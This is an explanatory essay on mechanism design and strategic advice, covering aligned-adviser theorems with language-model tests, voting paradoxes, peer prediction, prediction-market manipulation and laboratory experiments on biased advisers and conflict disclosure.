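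The third theorem is more practical: the user compares the advisers over a trial period and then consults only the one who serves her best. Any adviser could be chosen by behaving as a perfectly aligned one would. If the user were losing more than 2ε, at least one adviser would prefer the results of behaving that way. This argument requires no assumption about how information overlaps or how much an aligned adviser could teach her.

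Collina and colleagues tested the averaging condition with 100 variants of a prompt asking a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The target was the same model's answers to the original prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single variant. In a similar test on film ratings, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%, but weighting all the variants equally did worse than using the best one. With real survey answers and nine language models, the best non-negative weighting came closer to individual people's opinions than any single model did. These are average errors, while ε in the theorems is the largest error over all actions and states, which may be much bigger.

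They also computed equilibria of small versions of the trial-period game, with at most six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, the user did significantly better with two advisers than with one.

The model assumes that advisers commit to how they will respond, as a company does when it releases an AI model with fixed weights. It also assumes that the user draws the correct conclusions from what they tell her. Collina and colleagues suggest that AI models that change over time may need a theory closer to cheap talk, in which nobody commits.

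### Which kinds of disagreement help

Which pair of advisers the city should choose can depend on whether advisers commit. Suppose A wants to spend 4 million more than the city does on barriers and 2 million more on drains, and B wants to spend less by the same amounts. Their average interest matches the city's, so they meet Collina and colleagues' condition exactly, but Battaglini's method fails because their biases lie on one line. With the original A and B, Battaglini's method works, but every weighted average of their interests favours more spending on both items than the city wants. Adding a third adviser who wanted 6 million less on each item would make the average match the city's interest and leave Battaglini's method available.

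The two approaches also require different knowledge. Battaglini's city must know the direction of each adviser's bias. A user who chooses among advisers after a trial doesn't need to know what any of them wants, but she must be able to tell how well their advice has served her. If she can't, the advisers have no reason to compete for her by being more informative, even if they are varied.

Neither approach generally protects against enforceable deals between advisers. The court is an exception. The lawyers' combined payoff is highest when the judge knows everything, so even a deal with side payments would not hurt her. A and B, by contrast, do best together when the city overspends by 3 million on barriers and by another 3 million on drains.

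The city can end up with the same result without collusion if it uses their advice badly. If it asks A and B for complete plans and they name their ideals, A says 62 for barriers and 35 for drains, and B says 60 and 37. Averaging the plans gives 61 and 36, so the city overspends by 6 million in total. One well-chosen question to each adviser would have given it the right plan.

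## Aggregating information through votes, markets and general mechanisms

A city with many advisers is more likely to put one question to everybody and count the votes, or to let people bet on the answer, than to design a separate question for each adviser. The classic theorems about these methods differ in what they assume people want and in whether they allow payments.

### Votes among people with the same aim

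The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a panel has an independent 60% chance of being right about whether the city needs a flood barrier, and votes for what he thinks. With three members, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432. With 21 members the majority is right 83% of the time, and with 101 members 98% of the time. The theorem depends heavily on independence. If all 101 members rely on the same flood map, the majority is right little more often than a single member.

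Condorcet assumed that people vote honestly. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that honest voting can be a mistake even when every voter wants the right answer. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a voter should vote according to what he would believe if he knew the others had split evenly.

Suppose three engineers decide by majority vote whether the city needs a barrier, and each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. Each runs a test that gives a warning 90% of the time if the city needs a barrier and 40% of the time if it doesn't. An engineer who sees a warning raises his estimate to 69%, so he would vote yes if he were deciding alone. But if the other two vote according to their tests, his vote matters only when exactly one of them saw a warning, which happens 18% of the time if the city needs a barrier and 48% of the time if it doesn't.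 In that case, the chance that the city needs a barrier is only 46% even if he saw a warning too, so he should vote no whatever his test shows. The panel is then right 82.5% of the time instead of 81%, even though it ignores one of its three tests.

The voting rule causes the problem. If the city built a barrier only when all three voted yes, each engineer would do best to vote as his test indicated, and the panel would be right just over 83% of the time. In Austen-Smith and Banks's basic model, honest voting is an equilibrium only under the rule that makes the best use of everyone's information.

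Unanimity suits these three engineers, but Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that it can work badly for a jury. For example, 12 jurors might each see evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and every juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if the other 11 vote to convict. If they were voting on their evidence, their votes would easily outweigh any evidence of innocence he saw, so he would vote to convict too.

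When conviction requires a unanimous vote, jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote to convict 81% of the time in equilibrium. The jury convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, honest voting would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict 0.4% of the innocent and acquit 1.9% of the guilty. Under unanimity, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises towards 16% as the jury grows.

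Nobody speaks before the vote in either model. Jurors who all want the same verdict could tell each other what they saw and then agree. But if some jurors had a stake in the verdict, their discussion would be cheap talk.

### Votes among people with different aims

When people want different things, a vote may not reveal even their preferences. Suppose 20 residents choose between a wall, new drains and a restored marsh, and the option with the most votes wins. Nine want the wall, seven want drains, and four want the marsh but prefer drains to the wall. The wall wins if everyone votes honestly, but drains win by 11 to 9 if the four vote for drains instead.

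Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule has such a flaw. Suppose voters may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule uses no lottery or payment. Then voting honestly is always best for every voter only if one voter is a dictator.

The theorem doesn't apply if only some rankings are possible. For example, if three people each have an ideal sum for the city to spend, and always prefer sums closer to it, the city can spend the median of the sums they name. If they truthfully name 40, 70 and 110 million dollars, the city spends 70 million. The person who wants 110 million gains nothing by naming 130 million, because the median is still 70 million.

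This rule makes people honest about what they want, but the city needs to know what they believe. An adviser with the kind of stake that Wüthrich and colleagues study gains from every extra dollar the city spends, so he would truthfully name the maximum of 130 million, however unlikely he thought a flood was. If such advisers voted, the city would learn only which side had more members.

### Bets on what other people know

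Payments can draw out private information if one person's information helps predict another's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed this for auctions in papers published in 1985 and 1988. Suppose a city is selling a drilling right to one of two companies. Each company privately values the right at either $50 million or $100 million. A company with the high value thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival also has the high value, and a company with the low value thinks the chance is 20%.

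The city would like to charge the winner its full value, but a high-value company could then claim the low value and save up to 50 million, so the city attaches a bet to that claim. A company that reports the low value receives 20 million if its rival does too, and pays 80 million if its rival reports the high value. An honest low-value company breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 20 equals 0.2 × 80. A high-value company that lies expects to lose 60 million on the bet, which is more than it could save.

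The city needs to know the probabilities to design this bet, and the companies must be able to afford it. If the probabilities were 51% and 49% instead of 80% and 20%, the bet would have to exceed 1.2 billion dollars, even though the right is worth at most 100 million. If the companies' values were unrelated, the city could not use any bet to tell an honest company from a liar.

Wüthrich and colleagues explain why this method doesn't solve their problem. The harder obstacle is that the city doesn't know how its advisers' beliefs and stakes are distributed, and it may not even know what kind of data they have. The other is that, in their model, one adviser's private information gives no evidence about another's. This second obstacle comes more from the model's assumptions than from facts about experts, since climate scientists study many of the same records.

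Another difference is that each drilling company has one private number, while an adviser has two, his belief and his stake. A scoring rule resembles Crémer and McLean's bet, except that the payment depends on whether the flood happens instead of on a rival's report. It can separate an adviser who puts the chance of a flood at 0.4 from one who puts it at 0.5, because they expect different payments from the same bet. But two advisers with the same belief expect the same payment from any bet on the flood, however different their stakes are.

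The report the city receives therefore mixes the adviser's belief with his stake. Under the quadratic rule from the flood example, an adviser who gains a tenth of a cent per dollar spent reports a number 0.06 higher than his belief. A report of 0.46 could come from him if his belief is 0.40, from a disinterested adviser whose belief is 0.46, or from a property owner whose belief is 0.52 and who loses a tenth of a cent per dollar spent.

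### Private information with several dimensions

Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, Benny Moldovanu and William Zame proved in 2006 that a very broad class of mechanisms fails when private information has several dimensions. They required honesty to be each person's best choice when the others are honest, even if he knew what they had reported. This condition is called *ex post implementation*. A mechanism that meets it, unlike Crémer and McLean's bets, doesn't depend on what people believe about one another. They assumed that each person's information has at least two dimensions and affects what the options are worth to others, and they placed no limit on payments. For almost all such valuations, every rule without lotteries that meets the condition makes the same choice whatever people report.

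The difficulty appears when two neighbours must choose between a wall and drains. Each knows his own taste for walls and something about the soil, which affects the wall's value to both of them. The first neighbour's payment can depend only on which project goes ahead and on what the second reports, because otherwise he would give whichever report got him the same project on better terms. He therefore gets the wall exactly when it is worth enough to him, so his taste and soil data can affect the choice only in the same proportion as they affect his own valuation. But the second neighbour also faces a price, and the first's information affects the second's valuation in a different proportion. The project must switch at the same point under both neighbours' prices for every combination of reports, which is possible only by coincidence.

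The flood problem is related, but an adviser's stake is worth the same to him whatever his colleagues know, and the city can base payments on whether the flood came. If the city wanted to count the advisers' gains and losses as part of the public good, it could use standard payments to learn their stakes. The difficulty arises because the city instead wants to respond to their beliefs and disregard their stakes.

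Sometimes a designer can keep people's reports from affecting the outcomes they care about. Wüthrich and colleagues cite work by Alon and others on choosing a committee from a group whose members all want to be on it. One solution is to divide the group at random and choose people from each part using only the votes of those outside it. This works because voters can be useful without judging their own cases. That isn't possible with a single flood barrier, because every adviser has a stake in the one decision they are all judging.

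| Result | What people privately know | Payments | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Evidence about the right answer | None | Nothing, if votes are honest and independent |
| Austen-Smith and Banks | Evidence about the right answer | None | Honest voting, if the rule doesn't suit the evidence |
| Feddersen and Pesendorfer | Evidence about the right answer | None | Accuracy under unanimity, even in a large jury |
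| Gibbard and Satterthwaite | Their preferences | None | Honest voting over three or more options without a dictator |
| Crémer and McLean | A value that helps to predict others' values | Unlimited | Nothing, if the designer knows the probabilities |
| Jehiel and co-authors | Several facts, some of which matter to others | Unlimited | Almost every rule that responds to reports, if honesty must be best ex post |
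| Wüthrich and colleagues | A belief and a stake | Limited, based on reports and the outcome | Reaching a target that responds to beliefs |

### Scoring people against each other

When nobody will observe the outcome, as when a website asks whether a restaurant is good, peer prediction can score people's reports against one another instead. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) illustrates its version with a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%.

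A dissatisfied buyer still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer was satisfied. If the website paid him for agreeing with the next review, he would pretend that he was satisfied too. Under peer prediction, the website turns his review into a forecast of the next one. If he says that he was dissatisfied, it forecasts a favourable review with probability 0.54. If he says that he was satisfied, it forecasts one with probability 0.71. It then pays him the logarithm of the probability that his forecast gave to the next review. An honest dissatisfied buyer expects −0.69 points, and one who lies expects −0.75. (The website can add a constant to make the payments positive.)

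Miller and colleagues also consider reviewers with a conflict of interest, such as the friends of a restaurant's owner. The website can scale up its payments to outweigh outside interests up to any size it chooses. In the example, a reviewer loses 0.06 points by lying. If a favourable review is worth 100 dollars to the reviewer, the website has to pay about 1,700 dollars per point. A favourable review then earns about 1,500 dollars more if the next reviewer agrees with it than if he doesn't.

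This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for paid advice, because the reviewer can't tell a small lie. He has only two possible experiences and two possible reviews, and the website knows what he would believe after each experience. If his belief could take any value and he could report it exactly, a small enough exaggeration would again cost him almost nothing.

The other reviewers' stakes are the more serious threat. Suppose one reviewer in five always writes a favourable review to help the owner, and the website doesn't know this. A dissatisfied buyer with no stake now expects the next review to be favourable with probability 0.63, so he does slightly better by claiming he was satisfied. If everyone reasons like this, all the reviews are favourable and nobody learns anything from them. Colleagues' lies can't distort an adviser's incentives in this way when his payment depends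 only on his own report and on whether a flood came.

A missing reviewer can cause similar damage. If people write reviews in sequence and the website scores each against the next, the last has nobody to be scored against and no reason to be honest. The second-to-last reviewer then can't count on being scored against an honest review, and the problem spreads back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve it by scoring the last few reviewers against each other in a ring and keeping their reviews secret until all of them are in. They also suggest waiting until the reviews are in and then choosing at random whose review each is scored against, which makes collusion harder. Neither measure helps against a group of reviewers who all favour the owner for their own reasons.

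Peer prediction also has problems when one report has to convey two pieces of information. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who has her own opinion of a proposal and some idea of what the computer scientists will think of it. If the panel scores her report against a computer scientist's, she may shift it towards his likely opinion. They suggest asking about each dimension separately, as a restaurant guide does with food, decor and service.

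### Manipulators who make a market more accurate

A prediction market lets people correct one another before the decision maker acts. Many such markets use a market scoring rule, which pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. With a logarithmic score and a scale of 1,000 dollars, a trader who raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 470 dollars if the event happens and loses 916 if it doesn't. If he believes the probability is 0.8, he expects to gain 193 dollars. A sponsor who starts the market at 0.5 can lose at most 693 dollars, however many people trade.

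This payment gives a trader who trades only once no reason to misreport. But according to *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018), scoring rules often lead traders who plan ahead to hold back information or deceive. If no one will ever see the outcome, the sponsor can score the traders against another participant's forecast, as in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). How much a trader could gain by lying then depends on how much that other participant knows.

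Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a trader who tries to distort a prediction market's price can make it more accurate. Critics often worry about such manipulation by people with an interest in a policy. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator wants the price to be close to a target of his own, which the other traders don't know exactly. If they expect him to want a high price, they allow for it, so his average target has no effect on prices. Only the unpredictable part of his trading can mislead them, and it also gives well-informed traders more to win.

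Their model builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 theory of trading. In a simple case of that theory, suppose traders' uncertainty about a contract's value has a standard deviation of 20 cents, and unpredictable orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 contracts. A single trader who investigates and learns the true value expects to make 1,000 dollars before the cost of investigating. If two traders investigate, each expects to make only about 470 dollars. So when an investigation costs 800 dollars, only one trader investigates, and the typical error in the price is 14 cents.

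Suppose a manipulator's trades double the standard deviation of unpredictable orders. With only one informed trader, the price would be as accurate as before, because that trader would trade twice as much. But two informed traders can now expect to make about 940 dollars each, so a second one investigates, and the typical error falls to 11.5 cents. This calculation treats the manipulator's trades as noise, while Hanson and Oprea let him choose them strategically.

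Their argument requires informed traders who have enough money to bet against the manipulator and who can find out the truth at a reasonable cost. The argument may fail if the manipulator is much richer than these traders. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators could destroy the information in a laboratory market.

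In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that manipulators make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to win money from them attracts traders and leads them to study the question. He presents this as a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee. He accepts that a manipulator who buys pushes up the price on that occasion, because other traders suspect that he may know something. A reader of the post asked how someone with information that nobody else could find would ever move the price, since he would look just like a manipulator.

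### Manipulators who know something

Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader of this kind in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. In their example, a health agency decides how much vaccine to buy based on a market's forecast of the chance of a widespread flu season. A vaccine maker with private evidence trades first, and a second trader, who has his own evidence but no stake in the decision, trades last. Everyone knows that the maker earns more if the final forecast is higher.

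In their numerical example, put here in dollars, the market scale is 1,000 dollars, and the maker earns 1,000 dollars more if the final forecast is 1 than if it is 0. The maker's evidence puts the chance of a widespread flu season at either 0.64 or 0.54. Whatever the second trader knows, he sets the final forecast 0.1 higher if he thinks the maker has the stronger evidence. If he took the maker's forecast at face value, a maker with the weaker evidence could report 0.64 and expect to lose 21 dollars in the market but gain 100 dollars in sales.

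So the second trader can't trust a forecast of 0.64, but he can trust one of about 0.75. A maker with the weaker evidence would expect to lose 100 dollars in the market by going that high, which would wipe out its gain. A maker with the stronger evidence loses only 28 dollars, and it accepts that loss in order to be believed. The second trader then corrects the exaggeration and sets the final forecast using everything both of them know. Chen and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take courses that less able workers would not find worthwhile.

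The maker can prove itself in this way only if it is willing to go at least as high with the stronger evidence as with the weaker. This condition always holds if the two traders' evidence is independent. It can fail if a maker with the weaker evidence expects to have an especially large influence on the second trader, because it would then pay more to mislead that trader than a maker with the stronger evidence would pay to be believed.

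Even when the maker can prove that its evidence is strong, there may be other equilibria in which it doesn't. In the same example, the maker could report 0.64 whatever its evidence, with the second trader treating any other forecast as a sign of weaker evidence. If his own evidence pointed to a widespread flu season, he would set the final forecast at 0.99, when the right figure was either 1 or 0.9, depending on the maker's evidence. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to think the informative equilibria are more natural. One is that the best of them costs the maker the least of any equilibrium that reveals everything.

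Information is lost more often when others are unsure whether the maker has a stake. A maker without one has no reason to give up anything to be trusted, so it reports 0.64 when its evidence is strong. A maker with a stake and weaker evidence can then report 0.64 too. Chen and colleagues prove that if the possible stake is large enough to make this copying worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals everything the maker knows, however small the chance that it has a stake.

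A small enough stake does no harm in this case. If raising the final forecast from 0 to 1 were worth less than about 210 dollars to the maker, it would gain less than 21 dollars in sales by copying, so the lie wouldn't pay. As in the restaurant example, there are only two possible beliefs, and reporting one while holding the other has a fixed cost. The impossibility theorem for paid advice allows every belief between 0 and 1, so under it no stake, however small, is safe.

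### Why the two theories of manipulation differ

Uncertainty about a trader's motives helps in Hanson and Oprea's market, where the other traders can pay to find out the truth themselves and lose nothing by discounting the manipulator's trades. It does harm in the model with the vaccine maker, who has evidence that nobody else can obtain. If the second trader discounts the maker's forecast, he loses that evidence too.

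The two papers also measure success differently. A market can become more accurate on average, as Hanson and Oprea predict, and still fail Chen and colleagues' test of whether it reveals everything its traders know. Both papers assume that traders cannot influence the event. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models traders who bet on an outcome and later vote on it.

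A decision maker who fears manipulation therefore needs to know who else could discover what the interested trader knows. If an oil company bets on next year's average temperature, other traders can study the same public weather records and profit from its mistakes. Those traders have nothing to check its forecast against if the bet is on the size of an oil field that only its own geologists have surveyed. The flood city is closer to the oil field case, because its target depends on each adviser's beliefs, which only that adviser can report.

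## Laboratory experiments on advice and manipulated markets

Laboratory experimenters set the true state and what each adviser gains from a false report, so they can measure exactly how far each report is from the truth. Researchers outside the laboratory rarely know either. But laboratory subjects usually earn a few dozen dollars at most and deal with anonymous strangers. Their behaviour shows how people respond to small, known stakes, not what an expert would do with a share of a construction contract, a professional reputation or long-standing clients at stake.

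### Unpaid advisers reveal more than theory predicts

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an unpaid adviser with a known bias reveals only which interval contains the true state. Cai and Wang (2006) tested this in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, using five possible states. Advisers revealed more about the state, and decision makers relied more on their messages, than the most informative equilibrium predicts. Both sides still earned about as much as that equilibrium predicts.

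*Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2025) reports two regularities in 25 years of such experiments, following a 2020 review by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim. As theory predicts, advisers reveal less when their interests are further from the decision maker's. But they add a varying amount to the true number instead of dividing the states into intervals. In the flood example, such an adviser might say 0.58 when the state is 0.50 and 0.40 when it is 0.30, whereas in theory he would say only "high" or "middle". A city that roughly knows the usual exaggeration can learn more from those numbers than from the two words.

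Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two explanations. People may have preferences beyond money, such as a dislike of lying, or they may reason only a few steps ahead. In equilibrium, advisers exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear until the message carries no detail. People who reason only a few steps ahead stop before that point, so some detail survives.

There is evidence that both aversion to lying and limited reasoning lead advisers to reveal more than equilibrium predicts. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, cite Uri Gneezy's 2005 finding that people were strongly averse to sending deceptive messages, compared with how they divided money when no message was involved. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese subjects revealed too much, as is usual, in a game with five states, but the same subjects came closer to equilibrium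 in a game with three. Simplifying the game should make the reasoning easier without making people more willing to lie, so this result favours limited reasoning. If that is the main cause, professional lobbyists with years of practice would probably reveal less than students who are new to the task.

### Two advisers and two circles

Battaglini's method for extracting the truth from two biased advisers requires the decision maker to combine their answers correctly. Vespa and Wilson recruited 249 students at New York University to test whether people can do this. In each group of three, a decision maker chose a point on each of two circles. The circles were marked in whole degrees, so there were 129,600 possible combinations. Two advisers could see the right combination, and each recommended a point on each circle. Everyone knew both advisers' biases.

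Each person earned 20 dollars for a round if the choice matched their ideal, and 8 dollars less for every 45 degrees between the two, down to a minimum of 5 dollars. The experimenters paid for two rounds picked at random. They used circles because a circle has no edge, which avoids Ambrus and Takahashi's problem of two reports that together imply an impossible state.

In the easiest version, each adviser was biased by 60 degrees on one circle and unbiased on the other, and the two advisers were biased on different circles. The decision maker only had to follow each adviser on the circle where that adviser had no bias. Vespa and Wilson score the results from 0%, for no information, to 100%, for always choosing correctly. Subjects averaged 77% in the last five rounds and chose the exact combination in 58 of 240 choices.

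In the hardest version, both advisers were biased by 45 degrees on both circles, in opposite directions on circle one and in the same direction on circle two. In theory, the decision maker can still learn everything, but the average score fell to about 40%. The average was about 57% in an intermediate version. Across these two versions, only one choice in 665 was exactly right.

An example shows what the subjects missed. Suppose the right points are 100 degrees on circle one and 200 degrees on circle two. One adviser exaggerates by 30 degrees and recommends 70 and 230. The other exaggerates by 50 and recommends 150 and 250. On circle one they exaggerate in opposite directions, so the gap of 80 between their recommendations is the sum of their exaggerations. Their average exaggeration is therefore 40, and subtracting it from the midpoint of 240 on circle two gives 200. On circle two they exaggerate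 in the same direction, so the gap of 20 is the difference between their exaggerations. The midpoint of 110 on circle one is too high by half that difference, and subtracting 10 gives 100.

The subjects treated each circle as a separate problem. On circle one they chose roughly the midpoint. On circle two they subtracted about 29 degrees from the midpoint on average, however far apart the advisers were on circle one. Vespa and Wilson estimate that subjects gave almost no weight to the information from the other circle, while the theory calls for a weight of one half. Erratic recommendations explain at most half of the lost information. A further treatment gave subjects 15 rounds of practice as decision maker instead of five, but this made no substantial difference.

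The advisers came much closer to behaving as the theory requires, and most exaggerated roughly in the direction of their bias. This suggests that a decision maker should simplify her own task. Vespa and Wilson propose framing the debate so that each adviser is unbiased on one of the issues. The flood city could frame its debate this way by using Battaglini's trade-offs, but its advisers would then have to think in unfamiliar units, and the experiment didn't test whether they could.

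Lai, Lim and Wang also found that two advisers conveyed more information than one when there were two issues. The two advisers conveyed less when their honesty depended on the decision maker holding implausible beliefs after the advisers contradicted each other. This result gives some support to the theoretical objection to equilibria that rely on such beliefs.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

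Professional rules often require advisers to disclose their stake, on the assumption that clients will then discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having people estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators were paid for accuracy. Their advisers had better information, but those with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimates were high. These advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict than when it stayed secret, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough.

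Disclosing a conflict of interest hurts the client if it increases the adviser's bias by more than it increases her discount. Suppose an adviser overstates the value of a jar of coins by 4 dollars when his conflict is secret and by 8 dollars when he discloses it. If the client subtracts an extra 2 dollars because of the disclosure, her estimate is 2 dollars further from the truth than if he had kept the conflict secret.

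Cain and his co-authors give two reasons for the larger bias. An adviser who expects his client to discount his figure has a strategic reason to raise it, as in the cheap-talk models. He may also feel morally free to exaggerate once he has warned her. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments. Sunita Sah directly replicated that study in 2019 and again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on the clients' estimates, accuracy or discounting. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves clients worse off.

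Other experimenters have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, attribute such results to feedback, sanctions and professional norms, which can restrain an adviser. They also object that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. The objection is reasonable, though Cain has an earlier finding of his own to defend. A doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient who sees no sign of dishonesty may not discount the doctor's advice at all.

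Reputation may achieve some of what people expect from disclosure. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave the advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. However, a reputation in the laboratory lasts only an hour or two, and losing it doesn't end an adviser's career.

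In theory, disclosure should help a decision maker more if she pays for advice. She can then deduct a truthfully disclosed stake from the adviser's fee, as Boutilier proposes, instead of judging how much to discount his report. The clients in the coin-jar experiments could only discount the advice they received, and they did that badly.

### Traders paid to push a price

Early experiments on manipulated markets were encouraging. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) had subjects trade an asset that paid one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and half knew the other, so between them they knew its value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck and colleagues, the other traders knew that the bias was upwards and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

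Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who saw only the prices and had to guess whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader received a hint that was right two thirds of the time. The manipulators earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed a given target value, which was unrelated to the asset's true value. They tried to push prices towards the target, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

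In both experiments, manipulators paid for their own trading losses, and each could leave the expensive trading to the others and still collect the bonus. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints by having only one manipulator active at a time and excluding his trading gains and losses from his pay. He knew the true value and had four times as much cash as any other trader. He earned $12.50 if the observers put all their money on the wrong outcome and $6.25 if they put half of it there.

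Eight ordinary traders took part in 20 three-minute trading periods. Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate from all eight hints. In another session without manipulators, where traders had more cash, the correlation was 0.59. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasts by observers with no previous experience had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, which is worse than random guessing.

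The manipulators could ignore trading losses, but they would have made a profit in almost 70% of their periods. The other traders lost an average of 9% of their money when a manipulator was active. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, informed traders profit at the manipulator's expense, but here the manipulator was the best informed person in the market.

Periods with a manipulator averaged about 26 trades, compared with 16 in periods without one. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and offers, so the unaccepted orders still contained information. The observers who earned the most used these orders and ignored prices. Deck and colleagues suggest that others could do the same when trading is unusually heavy, though they ask whether a manipulator who expected this would distort the orders too.

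These results come from one session of each type. The 20 periods share the same eight traders, so they provide much less independent evidence than 20 separate markets would. The experiment also changed several things at once. Its manipulators were richer and better informed than those in the earlier experiments, didn't pay for their losses, and always wanted observers to believe the opposite of the truth. It therefore shows that a market can fail under extreme pressure from manipulators, but not how much pressure is needed to make it fail.

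Manipulators can also do damage by making people distrust accurate prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), subjects played managers who could base a decision on a market. The managers relied too little on the prices when there were manipulators. Suspecting manipulation also led them to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

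### Decision markets without an outside stake

Traders in a decision market may have a reason to mislead even if they don't care what the decision maker does, because she cancels the trades on every option she rejects. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested how often people mislead for this reason. They recruited traders online and rejected nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules. The traders knew how many black balls two urns contained, 32 or 68 out of 100, and traded contracts on drawing a black ball from each. A computer then chose an urn, usually on the basis of the prices, and the traders earned money only on the market for that urn. The average payment was about $2.50.

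In the main experiment, 398 people each traded alone. When the computer drew from both urns, leaving no decision to influence, the final prices favoured the worse urn 17.4% of the time. When it always chose the urn with the higher price, the figure was 21.8%. Manipulation therefore did some harm, but much less than ordinary error by traders who had been told the contents of both urns. This is reassuring because successful manipulation earned, on average, five times as much as honest trading.

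Another version used a lottery that favoured the urn with the higher price. Traders manipulated prices just as much, and the computer chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time, so Teschner and colleagues advise decision makers to follow the market without randomising. Their lottery was a poor substitute for the one that Chen, Kash and colleagues designed. Judging from the error rates, it overruled the market about a third of the time, whereas the decision maker in Chen's scheme need do so only very rarely. Chen's scheme also removes the reason to manipulate by adjusting the scores for the probability with which the action was chosen. Teschner and colleagues describe no such adjustment, and they expected traders to still have some reason to manipulate.

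They then put 186 people into pairs and found no manipulation. They conclude that a second trader eliminates it, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish this. For lone traders, the chance to influence the decision raised the combined pricing error in the two markets by 5.7 points. For pairs, they estimate that it lowered the error by 0.6 points, but the standard error is 5.0, so the data are also compatible with a rise of 5.7 points.

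### Paying for accuracy against a stake

The experiments closest to the problem Wüthrich and colleagues study pay people for accuracy and also give them something to gain from the decision. Gimpel and Teschner ran decision markets of this kind in 2013. According to Teschner and colleagues, the traders manipulated the markets when they had an outside interest in the decision.

Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, studied a firm whose sales staff forecast demand for a product and whose operations staff decide how much to order. As Scheele (2017) explains in a thesis with the same title, sales staff who want to sell as much as possible gain from inflated forecasts, because these lead to larger stocks and fewer shortages. The experimenters penalized the sales staff for forecast errors. According to a University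 of Cologne summary, this led to truthful forecasts, and it worked best when overestimates were penalized more than underestimates.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows why an uneven penalty can help. Suppose a salesman gains 1 dollar for every unit he adds to his forecast, and pays 4 dollars for every unit by which the forecast misses actual demand in either direction. Adding a unit is worth it as long as

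1 + 4(1 − p) > 4p,

where p is the chance that demand will turn out below his forecast. He therefore raises the forecast until p reaches 62.5%. If the penalty for a forecast that is too high rises to 6 dollars a unit, he stops at 50%, and his forecast is the honest median.

The penalties work only if the firm knows what the salesman gains. With the same penalties of 6 and 4 dollars, a salesman who gains 3 dollars a unit names a figure that demand has a 70% chance of falling below. For a salesman who gains nothing, that chance is 40%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalties can restrain people with a known stake, but it doesn't test the central claim of the impossibility theorem, which concerns stakes the decision maker doesn't know.

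A payment that doesn't depend on accuracy can make advice more honest. In Angelova's *What renders financial advisors less treacherous?*, clients in an experiment paid an upfront fee to advisers whose commissions favoured certain products. The advisers became more truthful, although a purely self-interested adviser would have kept the fee and recommended whatever paid the highest commission. Both voluntary and compulsory fees had this effect. Advisers may have been returning the favour when the fee was voluntary, but that explanation fits compulsory fees less well.

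No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a proper scoring rule with a private stake in the decision, so the theorem still lacks a direct test. In a simple test, the experimenter could give each adviser a secret gain of 2 dollars for every unit by which he raises the reported probability, and pay him by the quadratic rule with k at 20 dollars. The theory predicts that he will overstate his belief by 0.10, and that doubling k will halve the overstatement.

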